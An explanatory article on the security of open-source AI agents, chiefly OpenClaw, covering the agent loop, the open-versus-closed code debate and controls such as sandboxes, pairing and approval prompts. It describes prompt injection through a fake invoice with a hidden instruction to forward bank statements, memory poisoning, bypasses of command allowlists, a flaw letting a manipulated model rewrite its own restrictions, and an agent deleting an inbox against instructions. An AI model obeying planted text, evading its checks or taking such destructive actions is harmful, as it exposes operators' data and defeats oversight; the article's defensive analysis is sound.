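# Open-source AI agents and whether they can be run safely

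## What an open-source agent is and who controls each part

An open-source AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer, for example by running commands, reading mail or spending money. Its developers publish the code for anyone to read, change and run. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs the tools the model calls and stores its memory. The developers of an open-source agent write the harness but usually use a model made by someone else.

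OpenClaw is the most widely watched of these agents. It is a personal assistant that people install on their own devices and use through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The project's introduction to OpenClaw lists inbox checks, calendars and recurring chores among its uses. The developers' post on version 2.0 describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Even that small job requires access to someone's email. Operators, the people or organisations that install, configure and run an agent, often grant it much more access, and a mistake or an attack can then affect anything the agent can access.

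### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The idea is older than OpenClaw. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, the model proposed a step towards it, and the program carried out the step and fed the result back to the model. AutoGPT drew a huge audience within weeks but was not much use in practice, because it tended to stray from the goal or repeat itself. Today's agents use the same basic loop with far more capable models.

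Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic complained about the trademark, so Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January, and then OpenClaw three days later because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project.

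By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub, a code-hosting site. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a May 2026 survey by Wang, Ba and colleagues, reported over 330,000 stars, and OpenClaw's GitHub page later showed 359,000 stars and 73,100 forks. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code under another account, so neither figure measures how many people run the agent.

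Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) identifies it as release 2026.8.1. The project numbers its releases by date, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* is a later one. OpenClaw's developers counted 933 contributors to version 2.0, 569 of them new to the project, and over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). That was roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. Nearly seven weeks had passed since the previous release, so the average was more than 300 a day. The new installer picks up existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, locally stored models and similar resources already on the computer, so newcomers have much less to configure.

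### The agent loop

The steps below follow OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation page, though most agents work in much the same way. In this example, an operator sends a Telegram message asking the agent to file an invoice that a plumber emailed that morning.

1. The message reaches the gateway, an always-on process that connects the chat apps to the agent. The gateway checks that the sender may use the agent and works out which session, or running conversation, the message belongs to. OpenClaw handles one turn at a time in each session, so a second message does not set off a rival run in the same conversation.

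2. The harness builds the prompt, which is all the text the model will see. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model has no access to the conversation's history or to its own capabilities unless the harness puts them there. The prompt therefore holds OpenClaw's standing instructions, the available skills, files from the agent's workspace, the conversation so far and the new message. One of those files might include a note that bills go in a folder named for the year.

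3. The harness sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to the company that hosts it. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. Here it names a mail search, with the plumber's name as the input.

4. The harness checks that the inputs have the form the tool accepts, and runs the tool. Plugins, which are pieces of code added to the harness, can block the call at this point. The model never touches the mailbox. The harness does, with access that the operator gave it.

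5. The result, in this case the text of the email and its attachment, goes back into the conversation, and the harness calls the model again. The model now names a tool that saves the attachment to the right folder. The harness runs that too and reports success, and on the third call the model returns plain text saying that the invoice is filed.

6. The harness sends that text to Telegram and saves a transcript. The agent may also write something to memory. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, memory consists of ordinary text files on the operator's disk: one for lasting facts, which the harness loads at the start of a session, and dated ones for daily notes. If the agent notes down that this plumber bills every month, the note will be there next time. Nothing carries over inside the model itself.

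Suppose a stranger sends a fake invoice with an instruction in white type to forward the operator's bank statements to another address. The instruction enters at step 4 in the tool's result, and at step 5 the model processes it in the same block of text as the operator's real request.

This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what an agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, attribute the weakness to harnesses joining trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single context, which often leaves the model with no reliable way to tell them apart. If the agent copies the planted line from the email into a memory file, the harness may load it again in later sessions. Wang and colleagues treat such poisoned memory as a separate threat.

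The damage depends heavily on what the tools at step 4 can reach. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and commands a program can reach. If the agent's file tools run in a sandbox that contains only the bills folder, a planted instruction could still cause the agent to damage the bills, but those tools could not reach any bank statements to send.

### Three meanings of "open"

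People use "open" to describe three largely unrelated properties of an agent, and a safety argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

Strictly speaking, "open source" refers to the harness code. OpenClaw's developers publish its harness code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice. Tencent and Z.ai, two Chinese technology companies, have announced services based on OpenClaw.

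A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone can then download the model, run it and train it further, including to remove its refusals. OpenClaw works with both open-weight and closed models. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, which are closed, alongside DeepSeek, which has open weights.

The remaining property is where the agent runs. An operator who keeps the harness on a machine at home decides which files it can read and can shut it down at any moment. With a hosted model, however, data still leaves the machine, because step 3 of the loop sends the prompt to the model's provider. By the second round, the prompt includes the text of the plumber's email.

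An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. IronClaw has open code, but according to *IronClaw*, its entry in the OpenAlternative software directory, it runs on NEAR AI's cloud service, inside protected hardware that keeps passwords and keys encrypted and inaccessible to the model. A company can put an open-weight model inside a closed product on its own servers. A commercial program can run on a customer's laptop while its maker keeps both the code and the model closed.

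*Hermes Agent*, from the AI company Nous Research, describes the agent of that name as self-hosted and released under the MIT licence, with lasting memory and skills that it writes for itself. Brethof AI's *Hermes Agent review* reports running it on Linux with an open model through Ollama, a program for serving such models, and finds that it works with more than 40 model providers. The review also counts five releases in eight days. According to the notes for the latest one, the previous release came from the wrong version of the code.

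Two smaller rivals of OpenClaw, NanoClaw and ZeroClaw, emphasize isolation more. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the operating system, and has less code for an attacker to target. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes ZeroClaw as a single program with built-in sandboxing that connects to over 70 model providers.

### Who can change and repair each layer

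Filing the invoice involved a harness, a model, possibly a skill or plugin, a computer with its settings, and an email from an outside sender. Different people control each of these.

Skills and plugins look alike to the person installing them but carry different risks. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes one that lets Claude fill out PDF forms. A skill's instructions take effect only when the model follows them. A plugin is added code that runs inside the harness with the harness's privileges, so a malicious one can do harm without any action by the model.

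Operators can get skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry of installable extensions. OpenClaw's *Skills* also gives commands for installing them from any Git repository (a store of code with its history) or from a folder on the operator's disk. An OpenClaw agent can also save and update its own skills. These changes take effect at once, though the agent announces each one and the operator can undo it. The author of an extension may therefore be a stranger, the operator or the model.

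When someone reports a flaw in the harness, the maintainers (the people authorized to accept changes and publish releases) can handle it through a security advisory, which records the flaw, its severity and the version that fixes it. They keep the advisory private until they publish it. One advisory in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, concerns a safeguard meant to stop the model from changing the gateway's saved settings. The safeguard relied on a list of forbidden changes, which the maintainers replaced in version 2026.4.23 with a short list of permitted ones. The harness now rejects all other changes. The maintainers rated the flaw as high in severity, even though only the agent's owner could reach the vulnerable function, because they do not count the model as a trusted party.

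Other advisories show the limits of the maintainers' protection. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) states that plugins run inside OpenClaw's process and that the project treats them as trusted code. An operator who installs a bad plugin therefore cannot rely on the harness to contain it.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can repair it | What the project's maintainers can do |
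|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Maintainers, in the official version; anyone, in a copy | Maintainers, by publishing a fixed release that operators then install | Accept or refuse any change, publish fixes and advisories |
| Model | The company that trains it; anyone, if the weights are open | Whoever trains it; an operator can only switch to another model, unless the weights are open | Recommend some models over others and adjust the prompt around them |
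| Skills and plugins | Their authors; the operator; for skills, sometimes the agent itself | Their authors; an operator can remove them | Scan and flag what is on ClawHub |
| Host machine and settings | The operator, and anyone else who can edit the files there | The operator | Choose the defaults, supply checks and write guidance |
| Incoming data | Anyone who can send an email or put up a web page | Nobody, in general | Filter or label it, and limit what the agent can do after reading it |

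The maintainers fully control only the first row, and only in its official version. They cannot install a fix on an operator's machine by themselves, or correct a copy that another company has built into its own service.

An attack can succeed through the parts in the other rows without any error in the harness code. In the fake invoice case, a stranger wrote the email, another company trained the model that followed it, and the operator had given the agent access to the bank statements. No single change to OpenClaw's code would fix all of these problems. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* reflects this division. The maintainers do not treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. They can still design the harness so that a manipulated model can reach less, which the same document gives as the aim.

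The table looks different for a vendor-run agent, which its maker runs as a service and can monitor, update or switch off. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can train the model, write the harness, run the servers and decide which extensions to admit, so it controls most of what the first four rows list. It has no more control than OpenClaw's maintainers over what strangers put in an email.

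## Three views on whether an agent should be open

Some people who build agents hold that publishing the code makes agents safe. Others think AI has made public code more useful to attackers. A third group considers the licence a side issue and wants agents that can do little harm when something goes wrong, whoever can read the code. Nearly everyone in the argument has a product to defend. Much of the argument is about ordinary software such as forums and calendars, and only some of that reasoning applies well to agents.

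### Openness is how agents become safe

Peter Steinberger defends his project in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw website with figures up to 30 April 2026. "Open is how we get to safe at all," he writes. He thinks nothing that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is safe by default, and he does not claim that OpenClaw was safe when he released it. He argues that openness made it safer faster. Anyone could read the code, so people attacked it and reported flaws. Companies adopted the agent anyway, and then had a reason to help fix it.

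He used to handle releases alone. The help he lists is considerable, with NVIDIA giving engineering time, Tencent adding full-time maintainers and a direct line to its security team for sharing vulnerabilities, and his employer, OpenAI, supplying a tool that searches for flaws. A closed product with one developer could hardly have drawn this help, since Tencent's engineers would have had no code to work on. But OpenClaw is, by his account, the most-watched agent project in the world. An obscure open agent attracts few engineers, though its code is also exposed to attackers.

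His argument draws on two older ideas. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. After a leak, a key is much easier to replace than a whole design. An agent's keys are its passwords and access tokens, so the agent should stay secure even if an attacker reads all of the harness's code.

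Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy. A harness that meets this standard loses nothing when its code is published. If a harness has an undiscovered hole in its login check, it does not meet the standard yet, and secrecy might still delay an attack. People sometimes draw more from the principle than it supports, since it gives no reason to think that publishing flawed code will get the flaws fixed.

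Defenders of openness cite the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people look at a program, the cause of any bug will be obvious to one of them. Raymond called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

Even when code is open, too few people may review it. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) wrote in February that nobody had reviewed OpenClaw's roughly 400,000 lines of code, which its developers had produced in weeks without a proper review process. Gavriel Cohen created NanoClaw, a rival that prioritizes isolation, and runs a company around it. Cohen argued that most open-source projects earn trust by staying small enough for people to read, and that OpenClaw had not. According to Steinberger's post, the project has since moved many features out of the core and into plugins. This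 leaves less code for an attacker to reach on a machine without those plugins, but it does not restrict what plugins can do once an operator installs them.

AI models can now look for flaws in code too. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) starts from a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had models attack a simulated company network. The models got further as they were allowed to process more text, and their progress did not level off within the budget. If finding flaws works like that in general, a defender has to spend more on the search than the attackers do. Shared code then looks attractive, because its users can pool their spending. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also concluded that open-source libraries become more valuable, since all their users benefit from the money that anyone spends on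 securing them.

Suppose a thousand companies run the same harness and each pays for $100 of AI scanning. Ignoring duplicated work, that harness gets $100,000 of scanning, while a harness that one company wrote for itself gets $100. The main difficulty, which Breunig also raises, is that a widely used package is more valuable to attack, so attackers spend more on it. If their spending also grows a thousandfold, the companies gain nothing by sharing a harness. Each company also has a reason to let the other 999 pay, so the argument depends on large users contributing, as some of OpenClaw's do.

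The UK government has made the most careful case for openness, though it had to do so quickly. In early May 2026 NHS England, which runs England's health service, reportedly ordered staff in an internal note to make several hundred code repositories private because AI had become so good at finding flaws. In *Open by Default After AI*, Kimmich and John (2026), who write as advocates of open source, found counts of the closed repositories ranging from nearly 200 to over 850. Independent researchers had already archived the code.

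On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, guidance that advises the whole public sector to keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception must write a short threat model naming the attacker and explaining what publication would add to the attacker's abilities and how harm would realistically follow. Exceptions need periodic re-approval.

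The two departments concede that source code helps attackers and that AI may make it more useful to them. They consider this effect modest compared with whether a system has weaknesses and how fast its owner fixes them. They attribute this judgement to user research but give no figures. In their view, hiding the code is no substitute for maintenance, and a team that cannot patch a system should find staff who can or retire it.

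This advice suits an agent less well than a government website. A department usually runs its own services, so it can fix the code and update the running system the same day. OpenClaw's maintainers have to wait for operators to install a fix, and until they do, attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw in their copies. The guidance requires agreed deadlines for patching serious flaws, but nobody has agreed to one for an agent on a home computer.

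In *Using AI agents effectively without trusting them*, Robin Linacre (2026) draws on experience in government to argue for openness in the code an agent works on, which need not be the agent's own. Linacre argues that agents are most useful when they can work for hours without asking permission, but that nobody should trust them with sensitive data. A sandbox confines the agent, but someone still has to decide what else to put in it. For closed code, that can mean checking every line for things the agent should not see. Code already on the public internet has nothing left to leak, so a team can put it in a clean sandbox and leave the agent to fix bugs or make the program faster.

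This seems right about secrecy. A manipulated agent could still add a back door to the code it returns, so someone has to review the code before running it. The argument also doesn't cover an agent that files invoices, because that agent needs the operator's private mail to work. Linacre acknowledges that some tasks need sensitive information and that people have to solve that problem separately.

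### Openness now favours attackers

In 2002 the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under idealised assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. If so, a lot depends on which side acts faster on what it finds. The scheduling software company Cal.com decided in April 2026 that it could no longer count on being faster than attackers.

Cal.com closed its code on 14 April, after five years as an open-source company. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, by its chief executive, Bailey Pumfleet, gives security as the only reason. Pumfleet argues that breaking into an application used to take a skilled attacker a lot of time, and that people lack the patience to find every flaw. AI models don't tire, and anyone can point one at a public repository. In a ZDNet interview, quoted in part in Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, he said that open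 code is "basically like handing out the blueprint to a bank vault", and that a hundred times as many hackers are now studying the blueprint.

Cal.com already runs the same models on its own code to look for flaws, according to comments posted in the company's name on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. It also pays for manual penetration testing and runs a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who report flaws. But each scanner finds different flaws, according to the comments, so a clean result from one proves little.

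Pumfleet gave a further reason at a conference in Vancouver in May, in a conversation with the head of the network-security company Tailscale, who published the transcript on a personal blog (apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*). Anthropic's Mythos Preview model might be able to break Cal.com's code, but Pumfleet could not use it for defence because Anthropic had given it to only a limited set of organisations, and Cal.com was not among them.

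This is the strongest part of the case, because an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find nearly all of them, which is very hard with tools that may be weaker than the attacker's. A commenter on Slashdot added that an attacker loses almost nothing when an attack fails, whereas a faulty security fix can open a new hole or destroy customers' data. Downloadable models of similar strength would end Pumfleet's handicap within months if the gap that Kimmich and John describe holds, but every attacker could use them too.

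The head of Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr, was more hopeful. Most software has never had a security review, and developers can now have a model examine every change. On this view, easy flaws become scarcer and software ends up harder to attack than before. Anthropic gave defenders a head start on that work by holding back Mythos Preview.

Another of Cal.com's arguments is much weaker. The company quoted Huzaifa Ahmad, head of Hex Security, as saying that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. Cal.com cited no study to support the figure, and a commenter on Hacker News asked the company to share the analysis.

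Cal.com left a version of its old code, Cal.diy, open under the MIT licence for hobbyists and developers. It offers calendar syncing, video calls, payments and a programming interface, according to OpenAlternative's *Cal.com*. It lacks team features, company logins and automated workflows, and daily.dev's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* repeats the advice to use it only for personal, non-production purposes.

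Pumfleet writes that the commercial code has diverged a good deal from this version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. His argument depends on those rewrites, because anyone can still read the earlier releases, and closing the repository hides only what Cal.com has changed since.

Many people did not believe the stated motive. Discourse (2026), a company that makes open-source forum software, called security "a convenient frame" for a business decision, but said it did not think Cal.com was acting in bad faith. It named three likelier pressures: competitors can copy open code and sell a hosted version at half the price, open-source communities argue with companies' decisions, and investors ask why companies give their products away. Commenters on Hacker News suggested a newer pressure, which is that rivals can now use a model to rewrite an open project and escape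 its licence.

Pumfleet told ZDNet that the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces", and that Cal.com would open its code again if the situation changed. The company also said on Hacker News that closing the code "hurts our business more than it benefits it". It said the business had been very profitable while open and had grown by 300% a year.

Outsiders cannot settle this, but one commenter proposed a fair test: Cal.com could state now what would have to change for it to reopen. In any case, a company can have a commercial motive and still be right about the risk.

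Discourse has a better argument about the risk. Models do not need source code to find flaws. They can work on compiled programs or probe a running service from outside, and any web application sends large parts of its code to the user's browser anyway. Closing the repository therefore hinders attackers somewhat but hinders outside defenders much more, because they lose the code altogether. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* cites a case in which a model, given only the raw machine code of an Apple II program from 1986, reconstructed how the program worked and found a bug in it. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Steinberger replied to Cal.com with the words "bad news" and a screenshot of an OpenAI model reverse-engineering closed software.

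Discourse also reports that one monthly release fixed 50 security issues, all found by AI scans. These scans are weaker evidence for openness than the security patches that hundreds of outside developers have sent Discourse over 13 years. The outside developers needed to see the code to write those patches, whereas Discourse's own staff ran the scans, and a closed company could have done the same.

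The argument about compiled programs also has a gap, because Cal.com runs its software on its own servers. An attacker gets only the parts that reach the browser and the responses to requests, never the compiled program. Several commenters on Hacker News made this point, and some added that secrecy is a good extra layer of security as long as a company does not rely on it.

The best argument for closing an agent's code applies mainly to agents that a company runs on its own servers. If people install the agent on their own laptops, closing the code would hide much less, because the whole harness is on the operator's disk and an attacker can install a copy and study it at leisure.

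Other arguments against openness are peculiar to agents, or at least much more serious for them.

Anyone can remove an open-source agent's checks. OpenClaw's harness, for example, blocks certain changes to the gateway's settings, and its licence lets anyone publish a copy without that block. But the checks in a harness mostly protect the operator, so removing them mostly endangers whoever runs the altered copy and the people whose data is on that machine. Someone who wants an agent for crime does not need OpenClaw, because the basic loop is simple. NanoClaw's first version was about 3,000 lines. If a company hosts the model, changing the harness does not remove the model's own refusals, although people may be able to remove them from an open-weight model.

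A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a service it runs can switch the service off, but OpenClaw's maintainers cannot withdraw the copies that other people have made. *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* acknowledges the same problem with government code, and treats it as a reason not to bother closing a repository late. It is equally a reason to think hard before opening one. A closed licence alone does not let a maker recall a program, because an old version can keep running on a customer's laptop unless the maker has built in forced updates. To have that power, the maker must run the service or control the updates.

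The argument about passwords is harder to answer. A security hole in a scheduling application exposes bookings, but one in an agent may expose its operator's mail, files and every account it can log in to. According to Software Engineering Daily's *NanoClaw and the Rise of Personal AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw left credentials exposed in the agent's environment and gave agents far more access than their tasks required. Steinberger's post reports that the project has been moving towards using references in place of secrets, which keeps the secrets out of prompts, logs and transcripts.

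If an attacker finds a flaw first, the victim loses much more when the flaw is in an agent than when it is in a calendar app. Being wrong about openness therefore does more harm with agents. A designer can reduce that harm without changing the licence.

### The design and the defaults matter more than the licence

Cohen assumes that an agent may turn against its operator because of prompt injection, a fault in the model or something nobody has thought of. Permission prompts and lists of safe commands are not enough in Cohen's view, because they sit in the same software as the agent, which can look for a way around them. Cohen argues that the operating system should confine the agent instead.

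Cohen's complaint about OpenClaw in February 2026 was mostly about its defaults. OpenClaw ran directly on the operator's machine unless the operator turned on a sandbox, and Cohen said most operators never did. Even with the sandbox on, all of an operator's agents shared one container, so the work agent could see what the family agent had stored.

NanoClaw's developers assume in their *Security model* that prompt injection will eventually succeed, and they ask what an agent can do once an attacker controls it. For example, the agent might obey the fake invoice's hidden instruction to forward the bank statements.

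- The agent runs in a container with only the folders that the operator has connected to it, which need not include the bank statements.
- The container holds no real passwords. They stay in a vault on the host machine, and a gateway adds them to outgoing requests on the way. The agent can use a login that the operator has granted, but cannot copy it and send it to the stranger.
- If the operator has turned on the network lockdown, the container has no route to the internet except through that gateway.
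- Some actions, such as installing new software in the container, wait until a person approves them. If no approver is reachable, the answer is no.

None of this depends on who can read the code, and neither does the attack. The stranger can put white text in an email without seeing the source code, and the same email might work on a closed agent.

Makers of closed agents have come to similar conclusions. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers say they put most of their effort into limiting what the agent can do, because defences inside the model will never work every time. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, sees a folder the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store.

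An agent can also be isolated without its makers' help. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) set up OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and PicoClaw, each in its own gVisor sandbox. gVisor stands between a program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary Docker container on Linux shares its host machine's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. Cohen's claim that an agent cannot escape its container under any configuration is therefore too strong.

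People who hold this view would change open and closed agents in much the same way. They would start every agent in a sandbox by default and keep passwords where the agent can use them but not read them. They would give each agent only the access its task needs, and agents that talk to different people would not share files or memory. Important checks would run outside the model.

The best reply comes from NanoClaw's developers, who admit in their documentation that "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated". A manipulated agent can still message everyone it normally writes to, read or destroy its whole workspace, spend money through the accounts it has access to, and poison its own memory. The developers leave the operator to deal with all four dangers, and the operator's only defence is to give each agent as little access as possible.

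People want agents for their access, but if an agent has permission to send email, running it in a container will not stop it from sending the wrong one. NHI Mgmt Group, which advises on the security of software credentials, judged NanoClaw's isolation a real gain but concluded that the risk for companies moves to handling credentials, checking generated code and overseeing the running agent.

Safe defaults can also make an agent less useful. NanoClaw's network lockdown closes an obvious route for stolen data, but it is off by default because it breaks any tool that needs to reach the internet directly. If a project built for isolation makes that choice, others will make many more like it. Steinberger complains that OpenClaw's maintainers tightened its security at the expense of ordinary users' features, mostly to counter threats that arise when several people share an agent. He designed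 it for one trusted person, and tells groups to turn on sandboxing and use separate agents and credentials.

Openness also matters for checking that the barriers around an agent exist. In the post, Cohen urges readers not to trust what they cannot read, and offers NanoClaw as code that a competent developer can read in an afternoon. That is an argument for small, open code, so the licence matters even to the leading advocate of design. However, NanoClaw relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a wrapper around the coding agent Claude Code, and the 3,000 lines a developer would read include neither.

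Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders could audit it. NVIDIA (2026), which offers its own sandboxing software for agents, tells operators to look for both an open framework that they can inspect and a sandbox with explicit permissions. Combining openness and sandboxing looks more sensible than choosing between them, because publishing an agent's code lets outsiders check its sandbox only if it has one.

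### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. **Can a harness contain a model that its makers did not train?** The case for design depends on this. If the walls hold even when the model obeys an attacker, it matters much less who has read the code.

2. **Do maintainers repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them?** Steinberger and Pumfleet both accept that AI finds flaws quickly in public code. They disagree about who benefits.

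3. **Can anyone police the extensions?** Years of public scrutiny of a harness do not help an operator who installs a skill that a stranger uploaded an hour ago.

4. **Do safe versions reach the people who run agents?** A repair protects nobody until operators install it, and a sandbox that they have to switch on protects only those who do.

5. **Does central control by a company help?** The power to update or shut down an agent everywhere at once protects users only if the company is competent and willing to admit mistakes.

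All five depend partly on who is responsible when an agent does harm. A company that must pay for a breach has a strong reason to contain its model, patch quickly, vet extensions and push out updates. But Steinberger writes that most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs.

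## Containing a model the project did not make

OpenClaw's maintainers do not make the models their agent runs on, so they cannot retrain one that obeys a planted instruction. They can only limit what the agent can then do. They write in their security guide that prompt injection "is not solved", and that safety rules in the prompt are "soft guidance only".

A model can also do damage without an attacker. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's entire inbox, although the user had told it not to delete any emails. The conversation had grown too long, and the automatic step that compressed it dropped the instruction from the prompt. Without permission to delete emails, the agent could not have deleted the inbox even after losing the instruction.

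*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the danger to the combination of four properties, each manageable alone. These agents read untrusted content, continue tasks without waiting for a person, accept extensions, and often have access to files, passwords and the system. A harness can limit some of these properties, but they are also why people install the agents.

### Identity first, then scope, then the model

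According to OpenClaw's trust model, most failures are simple cases in which someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked. The maintainers therefore put their defences in a fixed order. The operator first decides who can talk to the agent, then where it can act and with which tools. The model comes last, and the maintainers assume that someone will manipulate it, so they try to limit the damage.

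The order makes sense because checks on identity and scope are ordinary code. An attacker can influence a model's response by choosing how a message is worded, but the wording doesn't affect a check on the sender's account.

A trust boundary is a point where a system must check who is asking and what they are allowed to do. OpenClaw has one per gateway. Anyone who can message an agent can have it use its tools, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on that gateway. If a family shares one gateway, a teenager could ask the agent to look through a parent's messages, and the maintainers would not consider that a flaw. They support sharing among people who trust each other, such as a company team whose agent has its own machine and no personal accounts. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

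But identity checks do little against the fake invoice described earlier, because the operator is an approved sender and has asked the agent to read the mail. The maintainers acknowledge in the OpenClaw guide that an agent only its owner can message may still encounter planted instructions in web pages, emails and attachments. Nearly all the protection against such attacks has to come from limits on the agent's scope.

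### What the project refuses to count as a flaw

OpenClaw's maintainers count a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a documented boundary, such as a login check or a sandbox. Their list of rejected findings also includes attacks by one user of a shared gateway on another, and complaints that agents on the same gateway can read each other's conversations by default.

This rule makes practical sense because a report that a model obeyed a stranger's email would be true of almost any agent, and no change to the harness code would make it false. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw website that the project needed a way to separate real boundary violations from "OpenClaw doing expected OpenClaw things", because reports were arriving faster than people could investigate them. Some attacks that begin with an injection still count as vulnerabilities under the rule. Exploiting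 the flaw in the guard on the gateway's settings required a manipulated model, and the maintainers still rated the flaw high severity.

The case against the rule is that an attack can do serious harm without crossing any of those boundaries. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 advisories from January to April 2026. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads, but the paper treats that text as structurally important because an attacker who controls it works above every policy in the harness. The manipulated model makes ordinary tool calls, which the harness cannot distinguish from calls the operator wanted.

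The rule also makes an attack less likely to count as a vulnerability on a poorly protected machine, even though it can do more damage there. If an operator runs OpenClaw with no sandbox and no approval prompts, a malicious email has fewer boundaries to cross. The rule is a sensible way to decide what to patch, but the number of OpenClaw advisories is a poor measure of how often planted instructions succeed.

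### What each control stops

Pairing controls who can send the agent direct messages. By default, an unknown sender gets a short code that expires after an hour, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. An operator can instead keep an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted senders. The operator can also require people in a group chat to mention the agent before it responds.

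These checks stop strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they don't screen what an approved person forwards or asks it to read. In group chats, the default settings also put quoted replies and earlier messages into the prompt even when their senders are not on the allowlist, though the operator can filter these out. Suwansathit and colleagues found that several chat connections had checked senders' identities using details that users could change. The maintainers now put the word "dangerously" in the names of the settings that match people by name.

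Tool policy determines which tools the model can call. If the operator removes the tool that runs commands, instructions in an email cannot restore it. This is probably the most dependable control, because the harness enforces it and nobody has to judge the request. But it cannot allow a tool for one purpose and block it for another.

With approval prompts, an agent asks a person before it runs a command. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the operator can block all commands on the machine, allow only those on a list, be asked about the rest, have another model review them first, or let everything run. The default for a single trusted operator is to let everything run without asking. In its trust model, OpenClaw describes this as an intentional choice for convenience.

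When approvals are on, each approval covers the exact command and the folder it runs in. If a script changes between the approval and the run, the harness refuses to run it. If nobody is available to answer an approval request, the harness refuses by default.

The list of permitted commands is weaker than it looks because the same command can be written in many ways. Suwansathit and colleagues describe bypasses that split a command across lines, shorten its options or call it through a program that bundles many others. They trace all of these to the assumption that the harness can determine what a command will do from its text. Approvals also don't limit what a permitted command can change once it runs.

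People also get tired of prompts. A post on the OpenClaw blog says prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", which has no prompts.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional mode in which a reviewer model checks any command that is not on the list. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command once and passes anything doubtful to a person. It receives the command and some technical details about it, so a planted instruction can reach it only through the command itself. But it does not receive the operator's original request, which makes it hard to spot a harmless-looking command that nobody asked for. The developers said they might make this mode the default for more users if it proved useful, but left the default unchanged.

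A sandbox keeps working after the model has obeyed an attacker, but it protects only what the operator has kept outside it, and OpenClaw leaves it off by default. Suwansathit and colleagues report that OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so the strength of the sandbox depended on how someone had configured the underlying container software. They counted 39 advisories about the sandbox boundary, two of them critical.

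With secret references, the settings point to where a password is stored, and the harness fetches the password when needed. The model can still use the account, and without a sandbox it may be able to find the password another way. OpenClaw keeps some login files and its conversation transcripts on the operator's disk, where any program with access to those folders can read them.

Separate gateways and credentials limit how far an attack spreads. If the work agent and the family agent run under different accounts on different machines, a malicious email to one does not give the attacker access to the other. The attack still works within the gateway it reaches, and the operator has to maintain two installations.

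The last control stops the model from rewriting its own restrictions. Its first version relied on a list of forbidden changes. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) reports that the list left out some sensitive settings as OpenClaw gained new ones. A manipulated model could have changed how commands ran, where network traffic went or where the harness sent credentials, and the changes would have survived a restart.

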